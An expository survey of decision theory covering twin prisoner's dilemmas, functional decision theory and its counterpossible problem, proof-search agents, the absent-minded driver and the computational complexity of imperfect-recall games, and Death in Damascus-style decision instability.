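In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe a single round between two identical deterministic programs that can't communicate. Each program cares only about its own payoff and knows that the other is identical.

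| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A causal graph of this game has a node for the agent's act and another for the twin's, with an arrow from each to the payoff and none between them. If p is the agent's credence that its twin will cooperate, intervening on its own act leaves p unchanged. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so CDT recommends defecting, and each program gets 1. The payoffs of 3 and 0 can't occur, because the same code can't give two different answers to the same input. The agent knows this, but intervening on its act removes the connection between the two acts from its calculation.

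Updateless CDT, which chooses a policy rather than an action, also defects. The agent observes nothing before it acts, so its only deterministic policies are "cooperate" and "defect". Each machine stores its own copy of the rule, and changing one copy wouldn't change the other. MacDermott and colleagues report the same result in their comparison of six theories.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein show that a CDT agent's decision to rewrite its program depends on when it is copied. If it can rewrite its program before the copying, it will make itself cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change. If its first opportunity comes afterward, it leaves its program alone. For the same reason, an agent sure to face a blackmailer who holds its original program would pay $49 million to stop a programmer from changing it to refuse, since giving in costs $100 million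 and refusing costs $150 million.

The remedy is to add a node for the computation that both machines perform, with an arrow to each act. Setting this node to "cooperate" makes both machines cooperate, for a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1. The arrows represent logical dependence, not a signal between the machines.

The opponent can also be an imperfect copy. Suppose it does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The modeller can add a node for this randomness, with an arrow to the opponent's act. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. With these payoffs, the agent should cooperate if its opponent matches it more than 75% of the time.

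### The formula of functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, turn this remedy into a general rule:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

P is the agent's credences, G is a graph with both causal and logical arrows, x is what she has observed, and V is utility. "Argmax" means she picks the act a with the highest value. The FDT(P, G, x) inside the brackets is a node in her graph that stands for the output of her own procedure. She needs a name for this output but doesn't need to know its value in advance. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can contain an accurate description of itself, so the self-reference is not a problem.

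FDT's formula differs from CDT's in two ways. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her procedure rather than on her physical act, and she uses what she observes to select the node on which she intervenes rather than conditioning on it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, but they use the simpler formula because the difference doesn't affect their examples.

They explain logical dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can expect the same from the other. Even if both calculators are pink, their colours aren't logically dependent, because buying a green one instead wouldn't have changed the colour of the other. Similarly, a predictor who models the agent's reasoning depends logically on her decision procedure, but a parasite that makes people like kittens doesn't. An FDT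 agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and pets the kitten, as Everitt and colleagues wanted.

### XOR blackmail

FDT and EDT both cooperate with a twin, but they disagree about XOR blackmail, named after the logical term for "exactly one of two". In the version by Soares and Fallenstein, an AI system that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the system perfectly. He sends a message asking for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. He explains this arrangement in the message.

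If the message arrives, an agent that follows EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, and the researcher can collect $100 million whenever there is no scandal. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the agent would reason the same way even if it knew its own motives perfectly.

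The table gives the values in millions of dollars, where q is the agent's credence in a scandal after it receives the message.

| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | −100 | −150 |
| CDT | −100 − 150q | −150q |
| FDT | −100.2 | −0.6 |

In the last row, an agent whose procedure pays receives the message in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and suffers the scandal in the rest, so its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2. An agent whose procedure refuses has an expected loss of 0.004 × 150 = 0.6.

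CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking an agent that refused what would have happened if it had paid. A CDT agent would answer that the message would still have come and the scandal still happened, which implies that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. An FDT agent would answer that the message would never have come.

### Supposing an output the procedure does not give

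A deterministic procedure returns only one act for a given input, and which act it returns is a mathematical fact. If the twin program cooperates, it is as impossible for that program to defect as it is for 6288 + 1048 to have a different sum. A counterpossible is a conditional whose antecedent is impossible, and FDT needs one for every act that the agent's procedure doesn't return. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of these conditionals, and call this "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT".

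Ideally, Yudkowsky and Soares would define an operation that revises the agent's credences on the supposition that any mathematical sentence is true. They don't know how to do this, so they assume that somebody supplies the graph. Statisticians can infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for logical arrows. FDT can express the twin game, and its advocates defend cooperating, but the values are defined only after a modeller has drawn the arrows.

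They regard this difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though its falsity may be impossible. People can often tell when somebody is predicting them, and an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change. The comparison with mathematicians is limited, though, because someone who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true is supposing something that may be so for all she knows, whereas an agent that has worked out its own output and considers a different one is supposing something it knows to be false.

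### Graphs and proof search

Soares and Fallenstein discuss two ways to fill this gap. In the first, the agent uses a graph with a node for its program. It sets that node to each act in turn, carries the change through the graph and picks the act with the highest expected utility.

Whoever builds the graph has to find every physical process that runs the agent's program, even if an opponent's version is disguised or written in another programming language. An opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time is harder to find, because it isn't a copy. The agent also needs a rule for how a change in one program affects another. A program that consults the agent's code clearly changes with it, but it is less clear what should happen to a program that uses a rough model of the agent, or one that tends to give the same answers without referring to the agent.

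The second method replaces the graph with a search for proofs. It treats the whole environment as a program E() that returns an outcome, and the agent as a program A() that returns an act. The method goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o and act a, it looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, of the sentence

A() = a → E() = o,

which means "if the agent does a, the outcome is o". It returns the first act for which there is a proof, or the first act in alphabetical order if there is none. In the twin game, the search goes as follows.

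1. Can it prove that cooperating gives 3? If the agent cooperates, so does its twin, and the payoff is 2. There is no proof.
2. Can it prove that defecting gives 3? If the agent defects, so does its twin, and the payoff is 1. There is no proof.
3. Can it prove that cooperating gives 2? It can, so it returns "cooperate".

Nobody has to identify the agent's twin, because a proof about the payoff must already take the twin's behaviour into account. An agent using the same proof search also refuses to pay the blackmailer who holds the agent's original code. No ordinary program can always tell that a proof doesn't exist, so Soares and Fallenstein offer the method as a definition of the best act rather than a program to run.

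The search can go wrong because a false statement implies everything. Suppose that High leads to an outcome of 3, Medium to 2 and Low to 1, and that someone uses the method to find the best act for a program that always returns Low. The axioms prove that this program doesn't return Medium, so they also prove "if it returns Medium, the outcome is 3". If the method checks Medium before High, it names Medium as the best act.

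This error would also ruin the twin game. If the axioms proved that the agent defects, they would prove that cooperating gives 3. An argument by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen rules this out when the method examines itself. Suppose the axioms proved that the method doesn't return some act. They would then prove that this act leads to the best outcome, so the method would return it, unless it had already found another act with such a proof. Returning the first act would contradict what the axioms had proved. Returning the other act would be safe, since a proof about what the agent really does is correct. The method therefore gets the best outcome that it can prove attainable.

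The argument protects only an agent that is evaluating its own options. It doesn't explain what it would mean for a program that always returns Low to return High, and Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would have options too. The method also lacks a version for uncertain outcomes, which would need expected utilities conditional on A() = a. That condition has probability zero for every act but one, and EDT has the same difficulty when an agent is certain of its act.

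Being able to prove more can also hurt the agent. In a game by Slepnev, a human and a proof-searching agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the two add up to at most 10. The human writes 9, trusting the agent to foresee this, and the agent does and writes 1.

### Is the supposition really impossible?

The phrase "the agent's decision procedure" can name the particular function she uses, whose outputs can't vary. It can also be a description that picks out different functions in different possible worlds, just as "the tallest person in the room" can pick out different people. On the second reading, "her procedure returns one-boxing" could have been true or false, since she might have had a different procedure. Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that this reading is enough to give FDT's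 answers in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion.

According to Kocurek, the impossible supposition arises only for an agent who is certain that she would still use the same function even if her procedure had given another output. People are rarely in this position, because few know what procedure they follow. A program that can read its own code might be in it, as might a theorist who is sure that she would follow FDT whatever it recommended. Schwarz had already asked, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, why the agent couldn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given act.

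Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. They object that the predictor modelled the function she actually uses, so she would still have to work out how the prediction would change. Kocurek's reading answers this objection if the predictor examined her, because it would have examined whatever procedure she had. Two programmers who happened to write the same program independently are a harder case, because either could have written something else without affecting the other. On this reading, their programs should therefore defect. Yudkowsky and Soares want logical dependence to cover such coincidences, including calculators that humans and aliens built without any contact.

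Kocurek also argues that an agent can reason coherently about an impossible supposition. Schwarz had objected that her credences would no longer obey the laws of probability, because she would remain certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Kocurek replies that she can treat the supposition as a change in what her words mean. To find out what would follow from it, she considers reinterpretations that make it true and checks what else they make true. A theorist who keeps the ordinary meanings can still describe her credences as coherent.

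Kocurek accepts that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that the choice depends on context. This leaves the main question about the twin game open, because one reinterpretation might change the program's output in both machines and another in only one. The proposal shows how the agent's credences can be coherent, but it doesn't determine which reinterpretation she should use.

### Which correlations count

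FDT takes account of some correlations that the agent's act doesn't cause and ignores others. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, thinks it distinguishes between them in the wrong way. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and a predictor relies on nationality alone. The predictor hasn't modelled anyone's reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. The decision theorist Abram Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill replies that FDT would then lose much of its appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

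MacAskill also imagines gradually changing a simple physical process into a predictor. At some point a tiny change would turn a mere correlation into logical dependence, and FDT would switch from taking two boxes to taking one. Every theory has thresholds where its advice changes, such as the 75% in the twin game, but the two acts are almost equally good near that threshold. In MacAskill's example, the values of the acts jump when the advice changes, unless logical dependence comes in degrees, which nobody has defined.

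His most basic objection is that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show the same digits as an ordinary one, but with a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one shows none. The two perform the same calculation if the foreign sign means "positive", and different ones if it means "negative". If FDT's advice depends on whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm, it also depends on how somebody chooses to read the symbols.

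An agent that uses proof search doesn't need to decide whether the calculators run the same algorithm, because it can deduce either display from the other. It can also try to prove what its own output would imply about the predictor's behaviour, whatever notation the predictor uses. This works only if the agent can find the proof, so it doesn't help with a predictor that merely resembles the agent.

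### Choosing a known loss

MacAskill's best-known example is about what FDT recommends. An agent must choose between two open boxes. In the left box she can see a bomb, which will burn her to death if she chooses that box. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box if and only if it predicted that she would choose the right one. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left her a note saying that it had predicted she would choose the right box.

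FDT tells her to take the left box. If her procedure chose left, the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb there, and she would have saved $100. MacAskill objects that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should never take the worse one. Demski replies that we should judge a policy by how well it does under the probabilities that define the problem. By that test, a policy of taking the left box even when it contains a bomb is better unless dying is more than 10²⁶ times as bad as losing a dollar. This explains the recommendation, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks she should act on what she can see.

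Another reader, commenting on MacAskill's essay, asks what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb. An updateless agent that sees the bomb then knows that the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes, and pays the $100 to take the right box. The objection applies only if the predictor showed the simulated agent a bomb.

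Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail. Someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should pay, he argues, even if people who never pay are rarely blackmailed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their agent will sometimes suffer the larger loss. In their version, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and can cause $1 million of damage, so FDT refuses as long as the blackmailer targets refusers by mistake less than 0.1% of the time. (The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which the agent would pay, but the arithmetic requires 0.11%.)

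Schwarz thinks FDT gives even stranger advice when the logical dependence extends to other people. Suppose that having children would make the agent miserable, and that her father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. Let a childless life be worth 10 to her, a life with children 4, and never having existed 0. If r is the probability that her father would also have refused if she refused, then refusing is worth 10(1 − r), so FDT tells her to have children whenever r is above 0.6. One reader objected that if the dependence were certain, it would run back through all her ancestors, and the story would contradict itself. Schwarz answered that the dependence only has to be probable.

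MacAskill adds that one can build cooperative agents without changing the decision theory. If each twin cares as much about the other's payoff as about its own, CDT recommends cooperating, because this raises the total payoff from 3 to 4 if the other twin cooperates and from 2 to 3 if it defects. He prefers to apply CDT separately to acts and to characters, so that defecting can be the right act even though being a cooperative person is better. Neither suggestion helps two selfish programs that meet only once, because changing one program's character after the copying wouldn't change the other's.

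### Updateless EDT as a substitute

Updateless EDT, which conditions on a policy before any observation, gives many of FDT's answers without logical arrows. In the twin game, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. In XOR blackmail, paying is worth −$100.2 million and refusing −$0.6 million, if the agent's policy isn't itself evidence of a scandal. An agent using this theory also takes one box when the predictor relies on nationality, if nationality is evidence about her policy.

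The substitute does less well when a policy is evidence of something like a parasitic infection. If infected people tend to have a policy of petting kittens, updateless EDT may tell the agent not to pet them. Counting only correlations between programs would not always avoid this. If a program tests people for the parasite and makes the infected ones ill, the correlation would count, although petting is no more dangerous than before.

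This may matter little in a population where everyone follows EDT, since nobody there pets kittens, whether or not they are infected. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the smoking lesion problem confused and advise philosophers to abandon it.

Certainty about one's own policy is a more serious difficulty. Updateless EDT conditions on policies, and an agent that can prove which policy it follows assigns the others probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT but say that nobody has defined conditional probabilities that work with false mathematical sentences. Updateless EDT is therefore an adequate substitute only for an agent that is uncertain about its own output. It doesn't help the program that reads its own code, which is the case where Kocurek's assumption is most plausible.

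### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents with this kind of uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. Each of an embedded agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour. The agent's act can then be evidence about what similar agents will do, and it chooses as EDT recommends.

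In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, each player's policy is best if the others keep theirs fixed. The only Nash equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. In an embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is best given how similar the players really are. If they are identical copies, each gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium even if they play only once. In the subjective version, each player's policy is best according to that player's own beliefs.

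Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in a repeated game come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. The agents need further conditions to approach an embedded equilibrium itself. Both results assume a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent initially gives positive probability to the true universe. This is hard to arrange, because the true universe includes other agents whose policies depend on their own hypotheses. Adding one agent's policy to another's list of hypotheses may change the second agent's policy, which the first agent must then add to its own list, and so on.

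To avoid this circularity, the paper constructs an idealised predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Its hypotheses include every computable universe, and it gives more weight to simpler ones. Two similar agents take less information to describe than two different ones, so the predictor begins with some expectation that other agents resemble it, even without access to their code.

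An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to agree on how to evaluate acts they don't perform. In classical game theory, a player assumes that if it had acted differently, the others would still have acted as they did. Embedded agents can assume instead that similar players would have changed their acts too. Two copies that always defect can't learn from experience which assumption is right, because they never see what happens when one of them cooperates.

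## Agents that forget where they are

Two copies of a program act alike although neither influences the other. A single agent is in a similar position if it faces the same choice twice and has forgotten the first time by the second. Game theorists say an agent has imperfect recall if it loses information it once had. To evaluate its options, such an agent needs credences about where in the problem it is. It also needs an assumption about whether changing its mind here would change what it does elsewhere.

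### The driver's plan

Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the best-known example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver in a bar is planning her way home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to her, and the second leads home, worth 4. If she drives past both, she must spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at either of them she can't remember whether she has already passed one. She knows all this before she sets out.

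Her plan has to prescribe the same thing at both exits. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but she can do better by tossing a biased coin at each exit. If she continues with probability p, the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Her expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Choosing at random helps only because she may pass through the same situation twice. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in problems where this can't happen, some plan without coin tosses does at least as well as any plan with them.

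Suppose first that she has no coin and plans to continue. When she reaches an exit, she thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and continuing only 1. She wants to abandon her plan, although her preferences have not changed and she always knew she would reach an exit. If she realises that she would have reasoned the same way at the first exit, she concludes that this must be the first exit and that she should continue after all.

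### Where she is and what she controls

Let c be the probability with which she expects to continue at any exit. One way to form credences is to weight each position by how often she expects to be there. She visits the first exit once and the second c times on average, so her credence that she is at the first is 1/(1 + c). With c = 2/3, this is 3/5. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues call this rule generalised thirding in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023).

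Under the rival rule, generalised double halving, she gives each whole journey its ordinary probability, leaving out any that never bring her to an exit, and divides that probability equally among the exits on the journey. Her credence that she is at the first exit is then (1 − c) + c/2 = 1 − c/2, which is 2/3 when c = 2/3. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. When she wakes, the first rule gives her a credence of 1/3 in heads, and the second gives her 1/2.

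She must also decide what to assume about her choice at the other exit. A causal theorist assumes that she changes her act only at this exit and follows her old plan at the other. An evidential theorist treats her choice at this exit as evidence that she chooses the same way at the other.

### The causal calculation

If the driver is at the first exit, continuing is worth 4(1 − c) + c = 4 − 3c and exiting is worth 0. If she is at the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting 4. With generalised thirding, CDT gives

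exit: 4c/(1 + c)

continue: (4 − 3c + c)/(1 + c) = (4 − 2c)/(1 + c).

These are equal only when c = 2/3. If she expects to continue less often than that, continuing looks better, and if more often, exiting looks better. So the best plan, continuing with probability 2/3, is the only one she has no reason to change.

The agreement follows from the product rule of calculus. If she raises p slightly at both exits, the plan's value changes by the sum of the changes from raising it at each exit separately. Continuing at the first exit gains 4 − 3p. Continuing at the second loses 3, but she reaches it only with probability p, so this contributes −3p. The sum is 4 − 6p, which is the slope of V(p). Dividing it by 1 + p gives the difference between the two causal values. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal plan passes this test in any problem.

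Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, is dissatisfied with this solution. At c = 2/3, both acts are worth 8/5, so the driver is indifferent and has no positive reason to use the right coin. The value of 8/5 is also odd, because the plan was worth only 4/3 in the bar, where she was already certain that she would reach an exit. If she has no coin, neither act is stable. The method does work if the first exit is worth 1 instead of 0, contrary to what Schwarz states, because the two acts then balance at c = 1/2, which is also the best plan.

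### The evidential calculation

Now suppose that the driver keeps the visit-weighted credences but takes a new probability p to apply both here and at any exit still ahead. If α is her credence that she is at the first exit, p is worth

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

With α = 3/5, this is highest at p = 1/3, so she wants to give up the plan of 2/3. But if she had expected to continue with probability 1/3, α would have been 3/4 and she would have preferred p = 1/2. Her credence and her choice are consistent only at p = 4/9, where α is 9/13. At the bar, she would value that plan at 4 × 4/9 − 3 × 16/81 = 32/27, or about 1.19.

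Piccione and Rubinstein's 4/9 is the usual answer for EDT with these credences, but the calculation is only partly evidential. Her choice settles what she will do at the next exit, yet tells her nothing about what she did at the last one. Schwarz lets α vary with the option she considers, so that α = 1/(1 + p). The value of p is then

2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p),

which is highest at about 0.53. This still isn't the best plan, because she counts two-exit journeys twice. She gives them double weight for containing two visits, and on each visit she supposes that she is choosing for the whole journey.

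Generalised double halving restores the agreement because each journey keeps its ordinary probability given p. The value is again 4p − 3p², so she continues with probability 2/3. But if she keeps α fixed while comparing options, halving doesn't help, and she settles on 1/2. The next table gives the probability of continuing for each combination, with its value in advance in brackets.

| What her choice changes | Generalised thirding | Generalised double halving |
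|---|---|---|
| The act at this exit only (CDT) | 2/3 (1.33) | 0.74 (1.32) |
| The acts here and ahead, with α fixed | 4/9 (1.19) | 1/2 (1.25) |
| The acts at both exits, with α varying (EDT) | 0.53 (1.28) | 2/3 (1.33) |

The same pairing appears in bets. Piccione and Rubinstein object to halving with a case like Sleeping Beauty's. At every waking, the agent can take a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A halver who values each bet separately accepts every time and either wins $1.10 or loses $2, an average loss of $0.45. But an evidential halver knows that if the coin landed tails she accepts twice, so she calculates the loss correctly and refuses. An evidential thirder makes the opposite mistake. If the bet wins $3 instead of $1.10, accepting it at every waking gains $0.50 on average, but she values it at 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2 = −$0.33 and refuses.

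*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining EDT with thirder-like credences despite objections of this kind. Anyone who takes that position has to deny that the choice at the exit should be judged by the plan made in advance.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, show that the causal pairing permits the best plan whenever the agent's choice is evidence only about exact copies of the agent, which might include simulations. They extend the result to parts of the world whose behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, although CDT may then permit worse policies as well. In some cases where the behaviour changes abruptly, no reasonable rule for credences makes CDT permit the best plan.

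### Does the driver control the other exit?

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defend the causal supposition by arguing that a driver at one exit can determine only what she does there. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to several critics, Piccione and Rubinstein ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince her that she will change her mind only this once, when she will face identical circumstances later. They find both suppositions plausible but neither universally valid.

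They also describe a version in which the driver does control the exit ahead. A program computes her probability of continuing, and at each exit she may accept its output or replace the program with one that uses a different probability from then on. The only output she never wants to replace is 4/9. (The reply gives 5/9 as the probability of continuing, but that is the probability of exiting.) A causal theorist can accept this answer, since replacing the program causes her later behaviour. So 4/9 is the answer to a problem in which she can bind her future self but not her past one, and she doesn't have that option in the original story.

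Piccione and Rubinstein point out that Savage's framework doesn't fit the driver's choice at the exit. A state is supposed to be independent of the act, but whether she is at the second exit depends on what she did at the first, where she faced the same choice. This problem doesn't arise when she plans in the bar, because she can treat the whole plan as a single act.

### Three standards for a solution

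Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues generalise the example to any finite decision tree. They group the agent's decision points into information sets, each containing points that the agent can't tell apart. A strategy gives the probability of each act at every information set. The driver has one information set, containing both exits. An agent is absent-minded if it can enter the same information set more than once on a single path through the tree.

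A strategy is optimal in advance if no other strategy has a higher expected value at the start. It is an evidential equilibrium if the agent can't gain by changing the probabilities of its acts throughout any one information set while keeping those at other sets fixed. It is a causal equilibrium if the agent can't gain by changing its act on a single visit to an information set, when it uses generalised thirding to set its credences about where it is.

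Every optimal strategy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but neither converse holds. Suppose the driver's home is at the third of three exits and is worth 6, and every other destination is worth 0. Always exiting is a causal equilibrium, because if she continued just once, she would leave at the second exit and still get 0. It isn't an evidential equilibrium, because tossing a fair coin at every exit would be worth 6/8 = 0.75. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an evidential equilibrium that isn't optimal. An agent goes left or right, forgets which, and chooses again. Going left twice is worth 1, going right twice is worth 2, and a mismatch is worth 0. Going left twice is an evidential equilibrium, since changing either choice alone produces a mismatch.

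Evidential and causal equilibria coincide if the agent is never absent-minded. If there is only one information set, every evidential equilibrium is optimal in advance. In the original driver problem, all three standards give 2/3.

If the driver could tell the exits apart, she would get 4, three times the value of her best plan. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, call this ratio the value of recall. They also show that under the weaker standards, a better memory can leave even a lone agent worse off. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 4 and the motel 0. Without memory, the only causal equilibrium is to continue with probability 3/8, which is worth about 1.56. With memory, one equilibrium is to exit at the first and continue at the second, which is worth only 1. She can't improve on it by changing one act, because continuing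 at the first exit would take her to the motel, and she never reaches the second. Berker and colleagues regard such results as a pathology, since the agent could always ignore what it remembers, and they refine the standards to exclude these equilibria.

### When the best plan is too hard to find

The best plan is well defined in all these problems, but finding it may take too long. With perfect recall, a lone agent can find it efficiently. With imperfect recall, even deciding whether some strategy reaches a given value is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for a large family of problems that are widely believed to have none.

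Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues prove this by turning a logical puzzle into a decision problem. The puzzle is to make every clause in a list true at once, where each clause involves three true-or-false variables. In the decision problem, chance picks a clause, and the agent assigns values to its three variables one at a time. At each step the agent knows only which variable it is considering, so it can't adapt its answer to the clause. It receives 1 if the clause is true. A strategy with an expected value of 1 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

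Causal equilibria are easier to find because they are exactly the points that satisfy the first-order optimality conditions, or Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. At such a point, no small permitted shift in the probabilities improves the strategy's value to first order. The driver's problem, where the slope is 4 − 6p, is the simplest example. A computer can therefore look for a causal equilibrium by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities in the direction that improves the value fastest.

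An efficient algorithm can roughly approximate a lone agent's causal equilibria. The 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues gives one for evidential equilibria too, but only when the number of acts per information set has a fixed limit. Without that limit, no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely held assumption about computation is false. High precision is hard to reach for both kinds of equilibrium, and probably harder for evidential ones. A proposed solution is also easier to check in the causal case, because one has to test only switches to a single definite act, while an evidential check has to consider every mixture of acts.

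The gap widens when there are several agents. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that a causal equilibrium always exists, and that finding one is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. An evidential equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is probably harder than any problem in NP.

These results give researchers a practical reason to settle for causal equilibria. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several methods on 61 problems. Some problems involved testing an AI system that can't tell a simulation from real use, and others involved systems that must delete private data. A leading commercial program that searches for the best plan finished only on tiny problems, while gradient descent found causal equilibria in much larger ones. Regret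 matching was faster still, often by several orders of magnitude. It keeps a running total of how much better each act would have done than the current mixture, and chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals. Its strategies were at least as valuable as those from gradient descent, and often more so.

The 2023 and 2024 papers both discuss whether this ease of computation is a reason for agents with limited resources to reason causally. The ease is a good reason to search for causal equilibria, but a weak one to think they are rational choices. The driver who always exits is at a causal equilibrium and never gets home. The advantage also depends on accepting whichever equilibrium the search finds. The best causal equilibrium is the best plan, so deciding whether any causal equilibrium reaches a given value is again NP-hard.

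## Problems that respond to what the agent is expected to do

The absent-minded driver's best act at an exit depended on how often she expected to continue, because that expectation affected where she thought she was. An agent with a perfect memory can face a similar difficulty if someone has predicted her choice and set up the situation so that this choice turns out badly.

### Death in Damascus

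Gibbard and Harper took the standard example from an old story. A man in Damascus meets Death, who promises to come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because their appointment was in Aleppo. In the decision problem, Death works from an appointment book written weeks ago from reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if he is in the city named in the book.

Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, and the book is right 99% of the time whichever city the man chooses. If f is his credence that he will flee, his credence that Death will be in Aleppo is

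0.99f + 0.01(1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.98f.

CDT uses this number to evaluate both options. Staying in Damascus is worth ten times the number, and fleeing is worth 10 minus that product. The last column shows a version Khan discusses, in which the journey lowers the value of fleeing by 1.

| Credence in fleeing | Stay | Flee, free journey | Flee, journey costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 8.92 | 7.92 |
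| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8.92 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

While the man expects to stay, CDT tells him to flee, and once he expects to flee, it tells him to stay. Philosophers call this decision instability. The two options balance at f = 0.5 if the journey is free and at about 0.449 if it costs 1. (Khan gives 0.474, which doesn't follow from these payoffs.)

This difficulty does not arise in EDT. It values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at 0.1 minus the cost of the journey, so under EDT the man should stay if the journey costs anything. FDT gives the same values if the prediction depends logically on his choice. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses problems of this kind to argue for FDT.

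Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, follows the man's deliberation over time. At each moment he becomes more confident that he will do whatever currently looks better, which changes his credence about where Death is. He may swing back and forth, but under plausible assumptions he ends up at the balance point, where he has no reason to prefer either city and has to break the tie somehow.

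### Is instability an objection to causal decision theory?

Andy Egan presented several unstable problems as counterexamples to CDT. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) gives numbers for one of them, Murder Lesion. The agent has a gun pointed at a tyrannical king. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. In this problem, 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss. The lesion also makes them more willing to shoot, so 70% of people with it would shoot, compared with only 10% of people without it.

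The agent's credence that she has the lesion is initially 0.3, so CDT values shooting at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But of the 28% of people who shoot, three quarters have the lesion. If she supposes that she will shoot, her credence that she has the lesion is therefore 0.75, and shooting is worth −5. Egan objects that CDT endorses an act that the agent confidently expects to make things worse.

Armendt replies that shooting is rational under CDT only relative to the agent's initial beliefs. As soon as she leans towards shooting, she has evidence that she would miss, and under CDT she should then refrain. Joyce adds that the agent shouldn't act on her expected utilities until they reflect all her relevant evidence, including the evidence from her own preferences. Her deliberation then ends with a credence of 0.5 that she has the lesion, and both options are then worth 0.

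Her resulting probability of shooting depends on which conditional probabilities she held fixed. It is 0.6 if she kept the probability of the lesion given each act, and 0.4 if she kept the probability of each act given the lesion or its absence. Joyce prefers the second method but has no principled argument against the first.

These replies show that CDT doesn't require her to shoot. It still permits her to, because the two options end up equal, whereas Egan's intuition was that only refraining is rational. Joyce rejects that intuition.

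### Ratifiability

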